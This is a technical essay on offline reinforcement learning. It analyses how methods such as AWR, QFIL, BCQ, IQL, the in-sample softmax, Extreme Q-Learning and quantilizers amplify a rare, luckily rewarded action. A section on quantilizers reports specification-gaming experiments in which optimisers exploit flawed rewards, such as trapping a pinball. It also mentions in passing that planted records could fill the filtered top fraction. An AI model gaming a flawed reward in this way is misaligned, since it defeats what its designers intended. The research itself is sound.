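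Long trajectories can also make rare mistakes more likely, because every decision in a trajectory receives the same weight. A good driver's one wrong turn gets the same boost as the rest of the journey, even if the turn itself did not look good.

### How lucky records pass a filter

The simplest filter ranks trajectories by return and keeps the best few per cent for imitation. A filter that keeps a fraction f of the data can multiply an action's share by at most 1/f. Keeping the best 10% of the A/B records leaves one B record and 99 A records, so B's probability rises to 0.01. Keeping the best 1% raises it to 0.1.

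More data doesn't stop lucky records from passing the filter. With 100,000 decisions, there are about 100 records of B, of which about 25 are wins. The best 1% consists of those 25 wins and 975 records of A, which gives B a probability of 0.025, 25 times its original share. The filter has removed the 75 losses that would have shown that B is worse. With a fixed threshold between 0.5 and 1, only wins pass and the learner always takes B, whatever the size of the dataset.

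Filters on estimated value can take losses into account, because B's estimate falls as losses accumulate. With only one record of B, however, they can amplify B even more than exponential weights do. A common version keeps every record with a positive estimated advantage. A's estimated advantage is only −0.0005, but that is enough for the filter to discard all 999 records of A. The learner then takes B every time, so the amplification factor reaches its maximum of 1,000.

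Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Quantile Filtered Imitation Learning*, replace the average with a quantile. In each state, their method (QFIL) draws actions from an estimate of the behaviour policy and computes their estimated values. It then imitates only the recorded actions whose values exceed the chosen quantile q. With q = 0.9, the learner expects to keep about a tenth of the data. The policy that QFIL aims for is

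π(a|s) = β(a|s)/(1 − q) for the actions it keeps, and 0 for the rest

This caps the amplification factor at 1/(1 − q), which is 10 for q = 0.9. A quantilizer, which chooses at random from the top fraction of a base distribution, has a similar cap.

The cap depends on the behaviour policy putting exactly probability q at or below the threshold. A and B violate this condition because A's value of 0.5 covers 99.9% of the distribution, which makes the 0.9 quantile 0.5. The algorithm keeps only values strictly above the quantile, so again only B remains, and its probability rises by a factor of 1,000. Keeping a random part of the tied records would restore the cap and give B a probability of 0.01. Exact ties are easy to produce with a few discrete actions, but they are unlikely with continuous actions and a neural network, since slightly different versions of A would get slightly different estimates.

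Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a lower limit on QFIL's improvement over the demonstrators. The limit is the improvement predicted from the estimates minus several error terms. One of these terms is 2√(ε/(1 − q)), where ε is the mean squared error of the estimates on the demonstrated actions. In the example, ε is about 0.00056. At q = 0.999, where B alone should survive even without ties, the predicted improvement is about 0.5 and this error term is 1.5, so the limit is negative and correctly does not guarantee any improvement. A designer would not know this, because computing ε requires the true values.

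In a small synthetic experiment, they also found that higher quantiles gave less biased but more variable policies and that the best quantile depended on the amount of data. Rewards were an exact function of state and action, so the variability came from fitting networks to few records rather than from lucky payoffs. QFIL scored 2 to 3 points higher than exponential weights on three standard datasets of moderately skilled robot behaviour. They chose filtering partly because of earlier evidence that weights have little effect on large, flexible networks, a concern that grows when no state occurs twice.

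### Clipping as an approximate cap

Very large weights destabilise training, so implementations usually clip them. Peng and colleagues report a maximum weight of 20, and Choi and colleagues report 100 in their AWR runs. Clipping also limits how far one record can move the policy.

At τ = 0.05, AWR would give B's record a weight of about 21,800, compared with a combined weight of 989 for A's records, so B's probability would be 0.96. Clipping weights at 20 reduces that probability to 20/(20 + 989), or about 0.02, and reduces the true expected loss from 0.24 to 0.005 per decision. With a clip at 100, the probability is about 0.09. Lowering the temperature further, for example to 0.02, hardly changes the clipped results, so within this range the clip roughly caps the amplification factor at 20 or 100.

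Clipping also weakens the bias towards gambles. With plentiful data and τ = 0.05, it reduces B's average weight from about 5,500 times A's to about 5 times. The imitator still chooses B more often than the demonstrators did, although B is worth half as much as A.

The cap is approximate because the factor equals the clipped weight divided by the average weight in the state, and that average can fall well below 1. A faulty record can cause this by raising V(s). If a logging error recorded B's reward as 200, the fitted average for the state would rise from about 0.5 to 0.7. Each record of A would then have an advantage of −0.2 and, at τ = 0.05, a weight of 0.018. B's weight would still be 20, but its probability would rise by a factor of 520, to 0.52. Clipping the rewards, or using a median instead of the mean for V(s), would guard against this better than clipping the weights alone.

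Extremely low temperatures make the cap ineffective in the same way. Brandfonbrener and colleagues note that clipped weights approach a simple filter on positive advantage as the temperature falls. At τ = 0.0001, A's tiny negative advantage shrinks its weight to 0.007, and B's probability is 0.75 despite the clip at 20. Sampling during evaluation can also undo the effect of a clip. If training holds B's probability at 0.02, the best of 50 draws is B about 63% of the time.

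A clip ignores the number of records behind an estimate, so it limits good rare actions as much as overestimated ones. If B always gave a reward of 1, and 1,000 records of B among a million decisions were enough to show this, a clip at 20 would still keep B's probability near 0.02. The learner would gain 0.01 per decision out of a possible 0.5.

### Do the weights explain losses on mixed data?

Cetin and colleagues investigated why adding data from other tasks makes offline methods perform worse. They trained simulated robots for several goals, such as standing, walking and running, merged the records and recomputed the rewards for a single goal. A total score of 400 across the four kinds of robot roughly matches the best recorded trajectories. AWAC's total fell from 355.5 on data for the right goal to 276.4 on the mixture, and its score on the humanoid fell from 70.6 to 18.2.

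Cetin and colleagues had four hypotheses, one of which was that the advantage weights were at fault. AWAC trains on small random batches and divides each weight by the sum of the weights in its batch. This biases the estimate of the training objective and adds variance, and they expected both to get worse on mixed data. For comparison, they built a version that draws records in proportion to exp(Adv/τ) and then imitates them without weights, which removes nearly all the bias.

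The unbiased version did no better than AWAC, scoring 355.9 to AWAC's 367.3 with large networks and five value estimators. Larger networks did help. Enlarging the policy networks from two layers of 256 units to five layers of 1,024, and the value networks slightly, raised AWAC's score to 355.9 with the usual two value estimators. This matches its earlier score on the unmixed data.

This is good evidence that batch weighting did not cause the losses in those tasks. It is only weak evidence about the effect of errors in the value estimates, because both versions have the same target policy, β · exp(Adv/τ), and learn their estimates in the same way. If the estimate for an action is inflated, both versions will give that action too much probability.

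The batch bias limits the amplification of B. With batches of 256 records, only about 23% of batches contain B, and in the others A receives all the weight. At τ = 0.05, normalising within batches holds B's probability to about 0.22, while the unbiased version would raise it to 0.96. Correcting the sampling error but not the value estimate would therefore make the policy worse.

Cetin and colleagues also question whether trajectory weights are necessary. On six datasets with 90% random behaviour and 10% better behaviour, they report that larger networks with ordinary sampling do about as well as trajectory weights. Their figures support this for implicit Q-learning, but not for TD3+BC. Implicit Q-learning, which evaluates only recorded actions, totalled 500.5 with a large network and 478.1 with trajectory weights. TD3+BC, which maximises estimated value with a penalty for leaving the data,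 totalled at most 326.5 with large networks and 474.6 with trajectory weights.

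## How in-sample offline reinforcement learning treats rare actions

In-sample offline reinforcement learning learns values and a policy while evaluating only actions that occur in the dataset. Its methods differ in how they combine the value estimates for a state's recorded actions into a single value, V(s), which they use to update the values of earlier states. An action recorded only once, such as B, has little effect on V(s) if the method weights actions by how often they occur, but it can determine V(s) if every recorded action counts equally.

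### The in-sample maximum

The simplest choice for V(s) is the highest estimate among the recorded actions. Fujimoto and colleagues use it in batch-constrained Q-learning, which they first define for a table of values. For each recorded step, the learner moves Q(s,a) a fraction α of the way towards the Q-learning target given earlier, except that the maximum covers only actions recorded in the next state. In each state, the finished policy takes the recorded action with the highest estimate.

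All that matters here about the count N(s,a) is whether it is above zero. B's estimate is 1 and A's is 0.5, so the learner takes B every time, and would still do so if B were one record in a million. A low count only delays this. With α = 0.1 and a starting value of 0, B's estimate passes 0.5 after seven updates, which takes about 7,000 random draws from the 1,000 records.

Fujimoto and colleagues prove that Q-learning on a fixed dataset finds the optimal values of a substitute environment, in which outcomes occur as often as they do in the data. In the substitute environment for A and B, B always gives a reward of 1, so B is optimal there.

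They also prove that, in a deterministic environment, the batch-constrained policy does at least as well as the demonstrators from any recorded state, provided the dataset records what happened next from every non-terminal state it reaches. If B's reward were always 1, the guarantee would hold and the learner would be right to take B. B's reward is random, so the guarantee does not apply, and the learner earns 0.25 per decision while the demonstrators earn 0.49975.

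In the neural version, BCQ, an action's frequency matters again. A generative model imitates the demonstrators and proposes n candidate actions, a second network may adjust each one slightly, and the learner takes the candidate with the highest estimate. If the model reproduces β exactly and there are no adjustments, the n candidates include B with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 1% for n = 10, 10% for n = 100 and 63% for n = 1,000. The amplification factor can't exceed n. With n = 1, BCQ imitates the demonstrators.

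Fujimoto and colleagues tested BCQ on 100,000 steps from an expert who acted at random 30% of the time and whose other actions were noisy. BCQ did much better than this demonstrator. The result shows that selecting by value can separate good actions from bad ones in noisy data, but the tasks again used simulated robots with largely predictable physics.

### Implicit Q-Learning

Implicit Q-Learning (IQL) replaces the maximum with a statistic that lies between the average and the maximum. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, describe three steps:

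1. Fit V(s) to an upper expectile of the estimates Q(s,a) for the recorded actions.
2. Fit Q(s,a) to r + γ · V(s′) by ordinary squared error.
3. Fit the policy by imitating the recorded actions with exponential weights.

The learner alternates between the first two steps. The policy affects neither step, so a policy that overuses B does not inflate the value estimates further.

An expectile is an average that gives values above it a different weight from values below it. At level κ, the expectile m satisfies

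κ · Σ β(a|s) · (Q(s,a) − m) over actions with Q above m = (1 − κ) · Σ β(a|s) · (m − Q(s,a)) over actions with Q below m

(Kostrikov and colleagues write the level as τ.) Level 0.5 gives the ordinary mean. For A and B, the condition is

κ · 0.001 · (1 − m) = (1 − κ) · 0.999 · (m − 0.5)

The solution is a weighted average of 1 and 0.5, with B's odds multiplied by κ/(1 − κ). The last column of the table below uses γ = 0.9 and the earlier example, in which the learner can stop and receive 0.6 or continue to the choice between A and B.

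| Level, κ | B's weight in the average | V(s) | Estimated value of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.5005 | 0.450 |
| 0.7 | 0.2% | 0.501 | 0.451 |
| 0.9 | 0.9% | 0.504 | 0.454 |
| 0.99 | 9% | 0.545 | 0.491 |
| 0.999 | 50% | 0.75 | 0.675 |

The learner correctly stops at every level up to 0.99, but at 0.999 it continues, as it would with the in-sample maximum. B reaches half the weight when 1 − κ equals its share of the records, so if B were a thousand times rarer, 1 − κ would have to be a thousand times smaller for B to have the same influence. Rarity therefore protects IQL's value step much better than it protects exponential weighting, where making B a thousand times rarer only halved the temperature at which B took over.

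The protection also holds when errors accumulate over many steps. In the earlier example of an endlessly repeated choice, the state's true value is 50. IQL estimates it as 50.4 at level 0.9, 54.5 at 0.99 and 75 at 0.999, while the in-sample maximum gives 100.

Common expectile levels are well inside the protected range. Kostrikov and colleagues used 0.7 for walking and running robots and 0.9 for AntMaze, in which a four-legged robot navigates a maze. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses 0.7 as the default in its code, and *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) calls 0.7 typical. An expectile above level 0.5 is never lower than the average and is conservative only compared with the maximum, although *From Suboptimal to Optimal* describes it as giving more conservative estimates than a simple average.

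Raising the level can help. Kostrikov and colleagues prove that V(s) approaches the highest value among the actions in the support as κ approaches 1, and they found a high level crucial in AntMaze. The AntMaze data contain few or no near-optimal runs, so the learner has to join good parts of different runs, which requires passing the value of the best continuation back to earlier states. IQL scored a total of 378.0 on the six AntMaze datasets, compared with 125.3 for a one-step method that learns the demonstrators' own values and improves on them once.

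*Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) found that a high expectile level cut IQL's total return by 16.2%, about as much as omitting reward normalisation did (17.2%). The cause could be overestimated rare actions or the harder optimisation problem that Kostrikov and colleagues expect at high levels.

### What the expectile does not protect

A simpler version of IQL would fit Q to an upper expectile of its targets. Kostrikov and colleagues rejected this version because a high target might come from a lucky transition rather than a good action. IQL instead fits Q by squared error, which averages over random transitions, and then takes the expectile across actions using those averages.

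This works when an action has many records. If 250 of 1,000 records of B have a reward of 1, the rejected version would value B at 0.75 at level 0.9, while IQL would correctly value it at 0.25. With a single record whose reward is 1, there is nothing to average, and both versions value B at 1. IQL also trains two Q networks and uses the lower of their estimates, but this doesn't help if both have fit the same lucky reward.

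For such an action, the other records in the state protect IQL. If the state had only ten records, nine of A and one of B, V(s) would be 0.75 even at level 0.9. The problem is worse when all the actions are rare. Suppose the 1,000 records were of 1,000 different actions like B, and 250 of them had a reward of 1. Every action has a true value of 0.25, but the 0.9 expectile of the separate estimates is 0.75, and the 0.7 expectile is 0.44. With continuous actions, hardly any action occurs twice, so IQL depends on the network to pool the records of similar actions.

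The expectile depends on B's share of the records, not on the amount of evidence about B. If a million decisions included 1,000 records of a good version of B, each with a reward of 1, V(s) at level 0.9 would still be 0.504. The learner would therefore stop at the earlier state for a reward of 0.6, although continuing was worth 0.9.

The policy step gives less protection than the value step. Kostrikov and colleagues used an inverse temperature of 10 in AntMaze, which corresponds to τ = 0.1. In the example of A and B, exponential weighting at that temperature gives B a probability of 0.13, or 0.09 with their clip on weights at 100. IQL can therefore value a state almost correctly and still choose B about a hundred times as often as the demonstrators did. With the inverse temperature of 3 that they used for walking and running, the probability is 0.0045. The benchmarks have different reward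 scales, so these figures are not predictions for them.

Raising the level also reduces the clip's effect. At level 0.9, B's unclipped weight is about 142, so the clip takes effect. At level 0.999, the higher V(s) lowers both actions' weights. B's weight falls to about 12, so the clip no longer applies and B's probability returns to 0.13.

### The in-sample softmax

Xiao and colleagues object that IQL depends on how often each action appears in the data. They expect it to perform badly when most of those actions are poor, because the many low estimates pull the expectile down. They make the same criticism of policies that must stay close to the demonstrators' behavior, and say that data from poor policies are common in industry. They want a learner to use the demonstrations only to identify the possible actions, and to ignore how often each was taken.

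Their in-sample softmax replaces the maximum with a smooth approximation to it:

V(s) = τ · ln Σ exp(Q(s,a)/τ), summed over actions with β(a|s) > 0

As τ approaches zero, V(s) approaches the in-sample maximum. The sum counts each action once, but the dataset supplies actions in proportion to β. To correct for this, Xiao and colleagues multiply and divide each term by β:

Σ exp(Q(s,a)/τ) = Σ β(a|s) · exp(Q(s,a)/τ − ln β(a|s))

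The right-hand side is an average over the demonstrators' actions, so the learner can estimate it from the records. The corresponding policy is

π(a|s) ∝ β(a|s) · exp(Q(s,a)/τ − ln β(a|s)) = exp(Q(s,a)/τ)

for actions in the support, and 0 for all others. Since exp(−ln β) = 1/β, the behaviour probability cancels. Exponential weighting lacks the −ln β term, so it keeps the factor β.

At τ = 0.1, B's estimate makes B 148 times as probable as A, so B's probability is 0.99, compared with 0.13 under exponential weighting. V(s) is 1.001, almost the same as the in-sample maximum, so the learner also continues at the earlier state when it should stop.

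Raising the temperature τ does not solve this. As τ grows, exponential weighting approaches the demonstrators' own action frequencies, but the in-sample softmax approaches equal probability for every recorded action. B's probability is 0.62 at τ = 1 and never falls below 0.5.

The softmax can make a rare mistake like B more common even without a lucky outcome. If B's one reward had been 0, its probability would be 0.0067 at τ = 0.1, nearly seven times the demonstrators' rate, and 0.38 at τ = 1.

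The practical algorithm, In-Sample Actor-Critic, fits a model of β to the data and then divides each record's weight by the fitted probability. B's final probability therefore depends on how well the model estimates a probability from one occurrence. At τ = 0.1, a fitted probability of 0.01 instead of 0.001 would lower B's final probability from 0.99 to 0.94. A fitted probability that was too low would push B's final probability even closer to 1.

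### Evidence for ignoring frequency

Xiao and colleagues compared In-Sample Actor-Critic with IQL and other methods in a small maze of four connected rooms. They collected 10,000 steps for each dataset and used an exact in-sample maximum, computed from counts, as the reference. In-Sample Actor-Critic found the same policy as the reference. IQL did poorly when the data were heavily skewed towards bad behaviour. Xiao and colleagues suggest this was because the expectile approximated the maximum poorly.

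This supports their criticism of IQL, but it hardly tests the risk from B. One dataset came from a policy that chose among four directions with equal probability, so the best direction made up about a quarter of the records in each state and was not rare. The maze has at most 169 positions, so there are on average at least 14 records for each position and direction. The paper also describes no randomness in the moves or rewards, and without randomness a single record is enough to show what a move does.

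IQL did better in a maze experiment by Kostrikov and colleagues. The dataset held one optimal run and 99 runs of random actions, and a quarter of all moves sent the learner to a random position. IQL at level 0.95 came close to the optimal values, while a one-step method's values shrank too quickly with distance from the goal. The random runs probably supplied many of the right moves. If the right move made up a quarter of the records in a state, level 0.95 would give it 86% of the weight.

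Xiao and colleagues found that In-Sample Actor-Critic did significantly better than IQL on all four types of dataset in tests on four simulated robots, with 40 runs per type. The p-value was 0.002 for data from a half-trained policy and close to zero for the other three types. IQL scored nearly as well on many individual tasks but much worse on two datasets of mixed quality.

They also tested three tasks with a few discrete actions, using data in which 4% of the steps were near-optimal and the rest came from an untrained network. A score of 1 matches the performance of the agent that supplied the near-optimal steps. AWAC is the exponentially weighted method from the previous section.

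| Task | In-Sample Actor-Critic | IQL | AWAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 0.997 | 0.986 | 0.880 |
| Mountain Car | 0.983 | 0.941 | 0.818 |
| Lunar Lander | 0.296 | 0.183 | 0.363 |

In-Sample Actor-Critic scored highest on two tasks and AWAC on the third, so keeping the behaviour probability in the weights did not always hurt performance. Every method scored far below 1 on Lunar Lander.

These experiments show that a learner can do better by ignoring how often an action appears in the data when good actions are rare and their value estimates are reliable. None of the experiments included an action like B, which usually turns out much worse than it did in the data.

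### Settings between the two extremes

A learner does not have to choose between keeping β and cancelling it completely. Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework*, put both rules on one scale:

π(a|s) ∝ β(a|s)^ρ · exp(Q(s,a)/τ)

The exponent ρ, which the paper writes as a ratio of two parameters, is 0 for the in-sample softmax and 1 for exponential weighting. Larger values of ρ move the policy towards the demonstrators' most common actions.

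At τ = 0.1, B's probability is 0.99 for ρ = 0, 0.82 for ρ = 0.5, 0.13 for ρ = 1 and 0.00015 for ρ = 2. An exponent ρ of about 1.7 would keep B at the demonstrators' probability of 0.001. Setting ρ = 0.5, which cancels half of β's effect, still makes B the most likely action.

Han and colleagues adjust the exponent during training so that the average of ln β over the policy's actions stays above a limit. A designer still has to choose that limit, and a good rare action lowers the average as much as a bad one with the same β.

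### Extreme Q-Learning and Sparse Q-Learning

Extreme Q-Learning also passes back a smooth maximum, but it keeps the behaviour probabilities. Garg, Hejna and colleagues (2023), in *Extreme Q-Learning*, fit V(s) by minimising the average over the records of

exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/τ) − (Q(s,a) − V(s))/τ − 1

Setting the derivative with respect to V(s) to zero gives

V(s) = τ · ln Σ β(a|s) · exp(Q(s,a)/τ)

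The only difference from the in-sample softmax is the factor β inside the sum. For A and B at τ = 0.1, V(s) is 0.514. The corresponding policy is the usual exponential one, which gives B a probability of 0.13. That policy's estimated reward is 0.565, and V(s) is lower because the method subtracts a penalty of 0.051 for departing from the demonstrators.

As with IQL, the protection weakens as the method approaches the maximum. V(s) is 0.657 at τ = 0.05 and 0.862 at τ = 0.02. At very low temperatures, V(s) is close to 1 − 6.9τ, where 6.9 is ln(1/0.001), so rarity again has only a logarithmic effect.

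Extreme Q-Learning's loss is very sensitive to the size of an outlying value. If B's estimate were 2 instead of 1, IQL's V(s) at level 0.9 would rise from 0.504 to 0.513, while Extreme Q-Learning's V(s) at τ = 0.1 would rise from 0.514 to 1.31. At V(s) = 0.5, the gradient from B's record would triple in IQL and grow about 22,000-fold in Extreme Q-Learning, where one such record could dominate any training batch that contained it.

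This sensitivity arises because Garg and colleagues derive the loss by assuming that errors follow a reversed Gumbel distribution, a skewed distribution that almost never produces values far above its centre. When a high value does appear, the best fit moves the centre, V(s), up towards it. B's high value comes from a lucky reward, which the assumption does not describe.

Garg and colleagues support their choice of distribution with measurements from a standard algorithm learning to make a simulated robot run. The errors between successive value estimates were skewed, and a Gumbel distribution fitted them better than a normal one. They attribute the skew to repeatedly taking maxima over noisy estimates, the same process that lets overestimates spread backward. They caution that shared network parameters and correlated errors may weaken the pattern in practice.

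The theoretical results on stability concern fitting V(s) to given values. The loss has a unique minimum, the fitted V(s) converges to the right answer as the number of samples grows, and at high temperatures the loss behaves like squared error. These properties do not correct a wrong estimate of B's value. The method beat earlier ones by more than 10 points on simulated kitchen tasks.

Mao and colleagues place Sparse Q-Learning in the same family as IQL and Extreme Q-Learning because all three build their targets only from actions in the dataset. Citing the paper that introduced Sparse Q-Learning, they write that such methods often cannot suppress poor recorded actions enough, because the computation must stay stable. They regard this as a weakness when poor actions dominate the data, and it is one when the rare action is good. In the A/B example, however, A looks like the poor action, and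 IQL values the state almost correctly because the 999 records of A keep 99% of the weight.

### The methods compared on A and B

The table compares B at one record in a thousand with B at one in a million. In both cases, B's single reward is 1, τ is 0.1 for methods that use a temperature, and there is no clipping.

| Method | V(s), B one in a thousand | π(B), one in a thousand | V(s), one in a million | π(B), one in a million | Depends on |
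|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-sample maximum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Presence only |
| In-sample softmax | 1.001 | 0.99 | 1.001 | 0.99 | Presence only |
| IQL, level 0.9 | 0.504 | 0.13 | 0.500 | 0.00015 | Frequency |
| IQL, level 0.999 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.5005 | 0.00015 | Frequency |
| Extreme Q-Learning | 0.514 | 0.13 | 0.500 | 0.00015 | Frequency |

Even in the million-record dataset, IQL and Extreme Q-Learning choose B 148 times as often as the demonstrators did. This does little harm because B was so rare to begin with that its probability is still low. The in-sample maximum and softmax amplify B by a factor of about a million, so they choose it almost every time, even though the other 999,999 records are of A.

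## What support constraints and density constraints guarantee

The in-sample maximum and the in-sample softmax use the demonstrations only as a list of permitted actions. Other methods also limit how often the learner may take each action on the list. Mao and colleagues sort the rules into three categories:

- A density constraint keeps the learned policy as a whole close to the behaviour policy. It requires D(π, β) ≤ ε, where D measures how far apart two distributions are.
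- A support constraint allows every action with β(a|s) > ε, at any probability.
- A sample constraint allows only the actions that the dataset records in that state, which means N(s,a) > 0.

B's behaviour probability is 0.001, so a support threshold of 0.001 or more excludes it. Any lower threshold, including zero, lets the learner take B every time. The sample constraint also allows this, because B has one record. A density constraint allows B but limits its probability, and the limit depends on both D and ε.

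Some methods fit more than one category. Mao and colleagues classify IQL as a sample-constraint method, but the exponential weights in its policy step come from a KL penalty. They classify BCQ as a support-constraint method. In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) instead say BCQ keeps the policy's distribution close to the demonstrators', which they consider too restrictive. Both descriptions can be right, because BCQ's amplification factor can't exceed its number of candidate actions. BCQ behaves like a density constraint with ten candidates and is close to a pure support constraint with ten thousand.

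### How much probability each rule allows B

Three common ways to limit the distance between π and β are

- the KL divergence, Σ π(a|s) · ln(π(a|s)/β(a|s))
- the chi-squared divergence, Σ (π(a|s) − β(a|s))²/β(a|s)
- a ratio cap, π(a|s)/β(a|s) ≤ M for every action

The KL divergence also has a reversed form, which averages ln(β/π) over the demonstrators' actions and is what ordinary imitation minimises. The table shows the highest probability of B that each rule allows. The last two columns compare the resulting policy with one that always takes A, when B makes up one record in a thousand.

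| Rule | Highest π(B), one in a thousand | Highest π(B), one in a million | Loss per decision if B is bad | Gain per decision if B always pays 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support, threshold zero | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Reversed KL of at most 1 nat | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| KL of at most 1 nat | 0.22 | 0.095 | 0.055 | 0.11 |
| Chi-squared of at most 1 | 0.033 | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.016 |
| Ratio cap of 10 | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.0025 | 0.005 |
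| Support, threshold 0.001 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(A nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is natural.)

Each rule scales the possible loss and the possible gain by the same probability, so B is worth taking only if the chance that it is the good version exceeds one third. The rule only sets how much the learner risks on its estimate. For a designer who cares only about average reward and knows the odds, the best policy is to take B always or never. A limit in between makes sense for a designer who doubts those odds or fears that B could be much worse than 0.25.

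### Why a limit on an average leaves room for one rare action

Each density rule limits a different summary of the amplification factor π/β over the actions that the learned policy takes. A limit on KL divergence bounds the geometric mean, which equals the exponential of the divergence. A limit on chi-squared divergence bounds the arithmetic mean, which equals the divergence plus 1. The ratio cap bounds the maximum.

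A KL divergence of 1 nat corresponds to a geometric mean of about 2.7. The learner can reach that mean by taking B in 22% of its decisions, a factor of 221, and A in the other 78%, a factor of 0.78. The KL divergence averages the logarithms of these factors, and the logarithm of 221 is only 5.4. The chi-squared divergence averages the factors themselves, so a limit of 1 allows B a factor of only 33.

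Setting both limits to 1 is arbitrary, and a designer could choose a stricter KL limit. A KL limit of 0.08 nats also limits B's probability to 0.033. But if B were a thousand times rarer in the data, the same KL limit would allow it a probability of about 0.01, while a chi-squared limit of 1 would allow 0.001. A policy that always chooses B has a KL divergence from the data of 6.9 nats when B is one record in a thousand and 13.8 nats when it is one in a million. The corresponding chi-squared divergences are 999 and 999,999.

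Averaging a limit over states weakens the guarantee in a second way. If the 1-nat limit applies to the average over states, the learner can take B every time in 14% of states like this one and copy the demonstrators everywhere else. An average chi-squared limit of 1 would allow this in only 0.1% of states. The ratio cap applies to each state separately, so copying the demonstrators in some states doesn't let the learner exceed the cap in others.

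### The quantilizer's guarantee

A quantilizer ranks actions by estimated value and chooses at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, which here is the behaviour policy. Jessica Taylor proposed it for agents whose goal omits something the designer cares about. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of her work, gives the example of an agent whose goal is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash.

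*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates and extends Taylor's theorems. A quantilizer takes an action with probability β(a|s)/q if the action is inside the top q fraction, and 0 if it is outside. An action on the boundary gets the remaining probability. No action's amplification factor can therefore exceed 1/q. With q = 0.1, action B gets probability 0.01 and action A gets 0.99. Quantile-filtered imitation lacked this boundary rule.

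Carey splits an action's true performance into an explicit reward U, which the learner can compute, and an implicit reward I, which it can't. In the example, U is the estimated value and I is the true value minus the estimate, so I is 0 for A and −0.75 for B. The demonstrations are k-adequate if the average of I over the base distribution is at least −k. For A and B, k is 0.001 × 0.75 = 0.00075.

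If no estimate is too low, every I is zero or negative. Raising each action's probability by at most 1/q can then make the average of I at most 1/q times as bad, which gives

true performance ≥ estimated performance − k/q

At q = 0.1, the estimated performance is 0.505 and k/q is 0.0075, so the guarantee is 0.4975. The policy's true expected reward equals this guarantee because all the error is on B and B is at its cap.

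Taylor also proved that no other strategy has a better worst case under these conditions. The hidden error might fall entirely on the action that a strategy amplifies most, in which case the strategy does no better than a quantilizer with the same maximum factor. If a strategy ever takes an action that has zero probability under the base distribution, its worst case is unbounded. Carey points out that this applies to any method that picks a single action from a continuous range, even if it also rewards closeness to the demonstrators, because every exact action in such a range has probability zero.

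The theorem doesn't determine the best q. For A and B, the guarantee is 0.5 + (0.0005 − k)/q for any q between 0.001 and 1. If k is below 0.0005, the guarantee improves as q falls, so the designer should take B every time. If k is above 0.0005, imitation (q = 1) has the best guarantee. The true k is 0.00075, which favours imitation, but computing it requires B's true value. An intermediate q is best only when some fairly common actions look clearly better than the average and rarer ones look better still.

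The guarantee is much weaker when some estimates may be too low. If I can be as high as c, Carey's version subtracts another c(1 − q)/q, which is 9c at q = 0.1. If A might be worth 0.1 more than its estimate, B could be worth about 100 less than its own without the demonstrators' average falling below expectations, because the hidden value of the common action would offset the hidden harm of the rare one. A loss that large is impossible if rewards lie between 0 and 1, but many tasks have no limit that rules it out.

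Carey proves two further results about errors of this kind. If I has a lower limit of −c but no upper limit, the best guarantee comes from either pure imitation or always taking the action with the highest estimate, never from a quantilizer in between. If I has no limit in either direction, only imitation has any guarantee.

### Three tests of quantilizers

Carey tested quantilizers on three tasks where the explicit reward was a flawed substitute for true performance. Each learner imitated the demonstrations with the highest explicit reward.

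| Task | Human demonstrations | Explicit reward | What the pure optimiser did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Position to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill instead of finishing |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Forward lean | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

Quantilizers had higher true performance than the optimiser on all three tasks. On Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did substantially better than imitation, while those with larger q gained little. On Mountain Car and Video Pinball, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, although the paper's abstract describes them as outperforming the baselines.

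Of the three tasks, only Video Pinball meets the conditions of the theorem, since trapping the ball can only lower true performance. Carey suggests that results might fall short of the theory because the learner has samples instead of the base distribution itself, and because a trained network only approximates the quantilizer. The amount of data may matter too. Keeping the top 1% leaves about 38 demonstrations on Hopper, 9 on Mountain Car and 4 on Video Pinball, which is too few for a network to learn much of the game.

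The flaws in these rewards were systematic. Leaning forward scored well in every demonstration. B's flaw, by contrast, is a single lucky draw. A quantilizer limits both kinds of flaw in the same way, but the experiments give no direct evidence about errors caused by low counts.

### The cap depends on an estimated probability

A ratio cap multiplies β, which the learner has to estimate. One sighting of B in 1,000 gives an estimate of 0.001, with an exact 95% interval from about 0.000025 to 0.0056. A learner with a cap of 10 would give B a probability of 0.01. The actual amplification factor is about 2 if B's true behaviour probability is at the top of the interval and about 400 if it is at the bottom.

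The error tends to go in the harmful direction when there are many rare actions. Any action that appears in a dataset of n records has a recorded share of at least 1/n, however rare it is. In Rashidinejad and colleagues' construction with 500 records, 125 million rare actions split 9% of the behaviour policy's probability, so each has a true probability of about 7 in ten billion. Any that appears has a recorded share of at least 0.002, which is almost three million times too high.

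A cap of 10 still helps there, but not as much as the number suggests. About 45 records show a rare action, and about half of those had the lucky payoff. The cap allows each lucky action a probability of 0.02, so together they can take up about 45% of the learned policy. The learner then loses about 0.11 per decision. That is half of what it would lose by always picking the highest average, but five times what the demonstrators lose. (Someone who deliberately adds records can fill the top fraction in the same way.)

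### The case for leaving probabilities free

Kumar and colleagues argue for support constraints by considering a behaviour policy that acts almost at random. A learner that must stay close to that policy's action distribution will also act almost at random, even if the data show clearly which actions work. They therefore restrict which actions the learner may take, but not the probabilities it assigns to them.

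Mao and colleagues express the same objection as an upper limit on performance. If the KL divergence in either direction is at most 2ε, or the total variation distance (half the sum of |π − β|) is at most √ε, then

η(π) ≤ η(β) + 2R_max · √ε/(1 − γ)²

where η is a policy's expected total discounted reward and R_max is the largest possible single reward. A density constraint thus ties the learner to the demonstrators' average quality, however good the best demonstration is.

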